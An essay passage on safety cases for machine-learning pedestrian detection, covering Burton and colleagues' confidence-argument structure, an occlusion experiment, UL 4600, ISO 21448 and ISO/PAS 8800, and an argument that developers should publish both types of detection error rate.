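Engineers already have a format for this kind of justification, the safety case. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues set out a general structure for it in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* and apply it to pedestrian recognition. The developer has to argue that its assumptions about the surroundings are valid, that the detector performance it requires is enough to make the whole system safe, and that the training and test data are adequate.

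Their example requires fewer than "FN%" missed pedestrians and fewer than "FP%" false detections per camera frame, and leaves both numbers open. The developer has to choose and defend them, and the value judgement belongs in that choice. The requirement also needs a limit for whole encounters, not only for single frames.

Burton and colleagues also show why error rates alone can be misleading. They identified parts of a neural network that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian's body, then covered the lower half of the pedestrians in test images. Ten of these parts were active for 80% to 85% of the uncovered pedestrians, but for only 5% to 25% of the covered ones. A detector that depends on seeing legs may do well on a test set of partly hidden people and still miss someone behind a low wall, if few people in the set are hidden from the waist down.

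The developer's claim applies only where its assumptions hold, so a developer can improve its figures by assuming easier conditions. If it assumes daylight, for example, people the robot misses at night don't count against it. In its justification, the developer should explain how the robot detects that an assumption no longer holds and what it does then.

Three standards already require much of this for road vehicles:

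- UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles, an independent assessment of it, and measurements in service that show whether its claims still hold.
- ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise although nothing has broken, such as a working camera that fails to recognise a person in unusual clothes. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that cause such failures and set criteria for how much risk may remain. Burton and colleagues note that an earlier version concentrated on driver assistance.
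- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with machine learning in road vehicles, including the safety requirements for a trained model and the data used to train and test it.

These standards call for reasons and evidence, but none of them prescribes a detection threshold, a cost ratio or a maximum miss rate for people. A manufacturer can choose its own limit if the assessor accepts its argument, and it doesn't have to publish that argument. The most useful additions would be a limit set by someone other than the manufacturer, and a duty to publish both error rates before and after each update.

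Outsiders need to know how often the robot fails to protect people, how often it stops unnecessarily, and how the developer counted both. They don't need the network, the training images or the raw threshold, which they could learn little from anyway. Manufacturers may object that publication would reveal trade secrets, and a competitor could learn from these figures that a detector is weak at night. But a city deciding whether to allow the vehicles on its streets after dark could learn this too.
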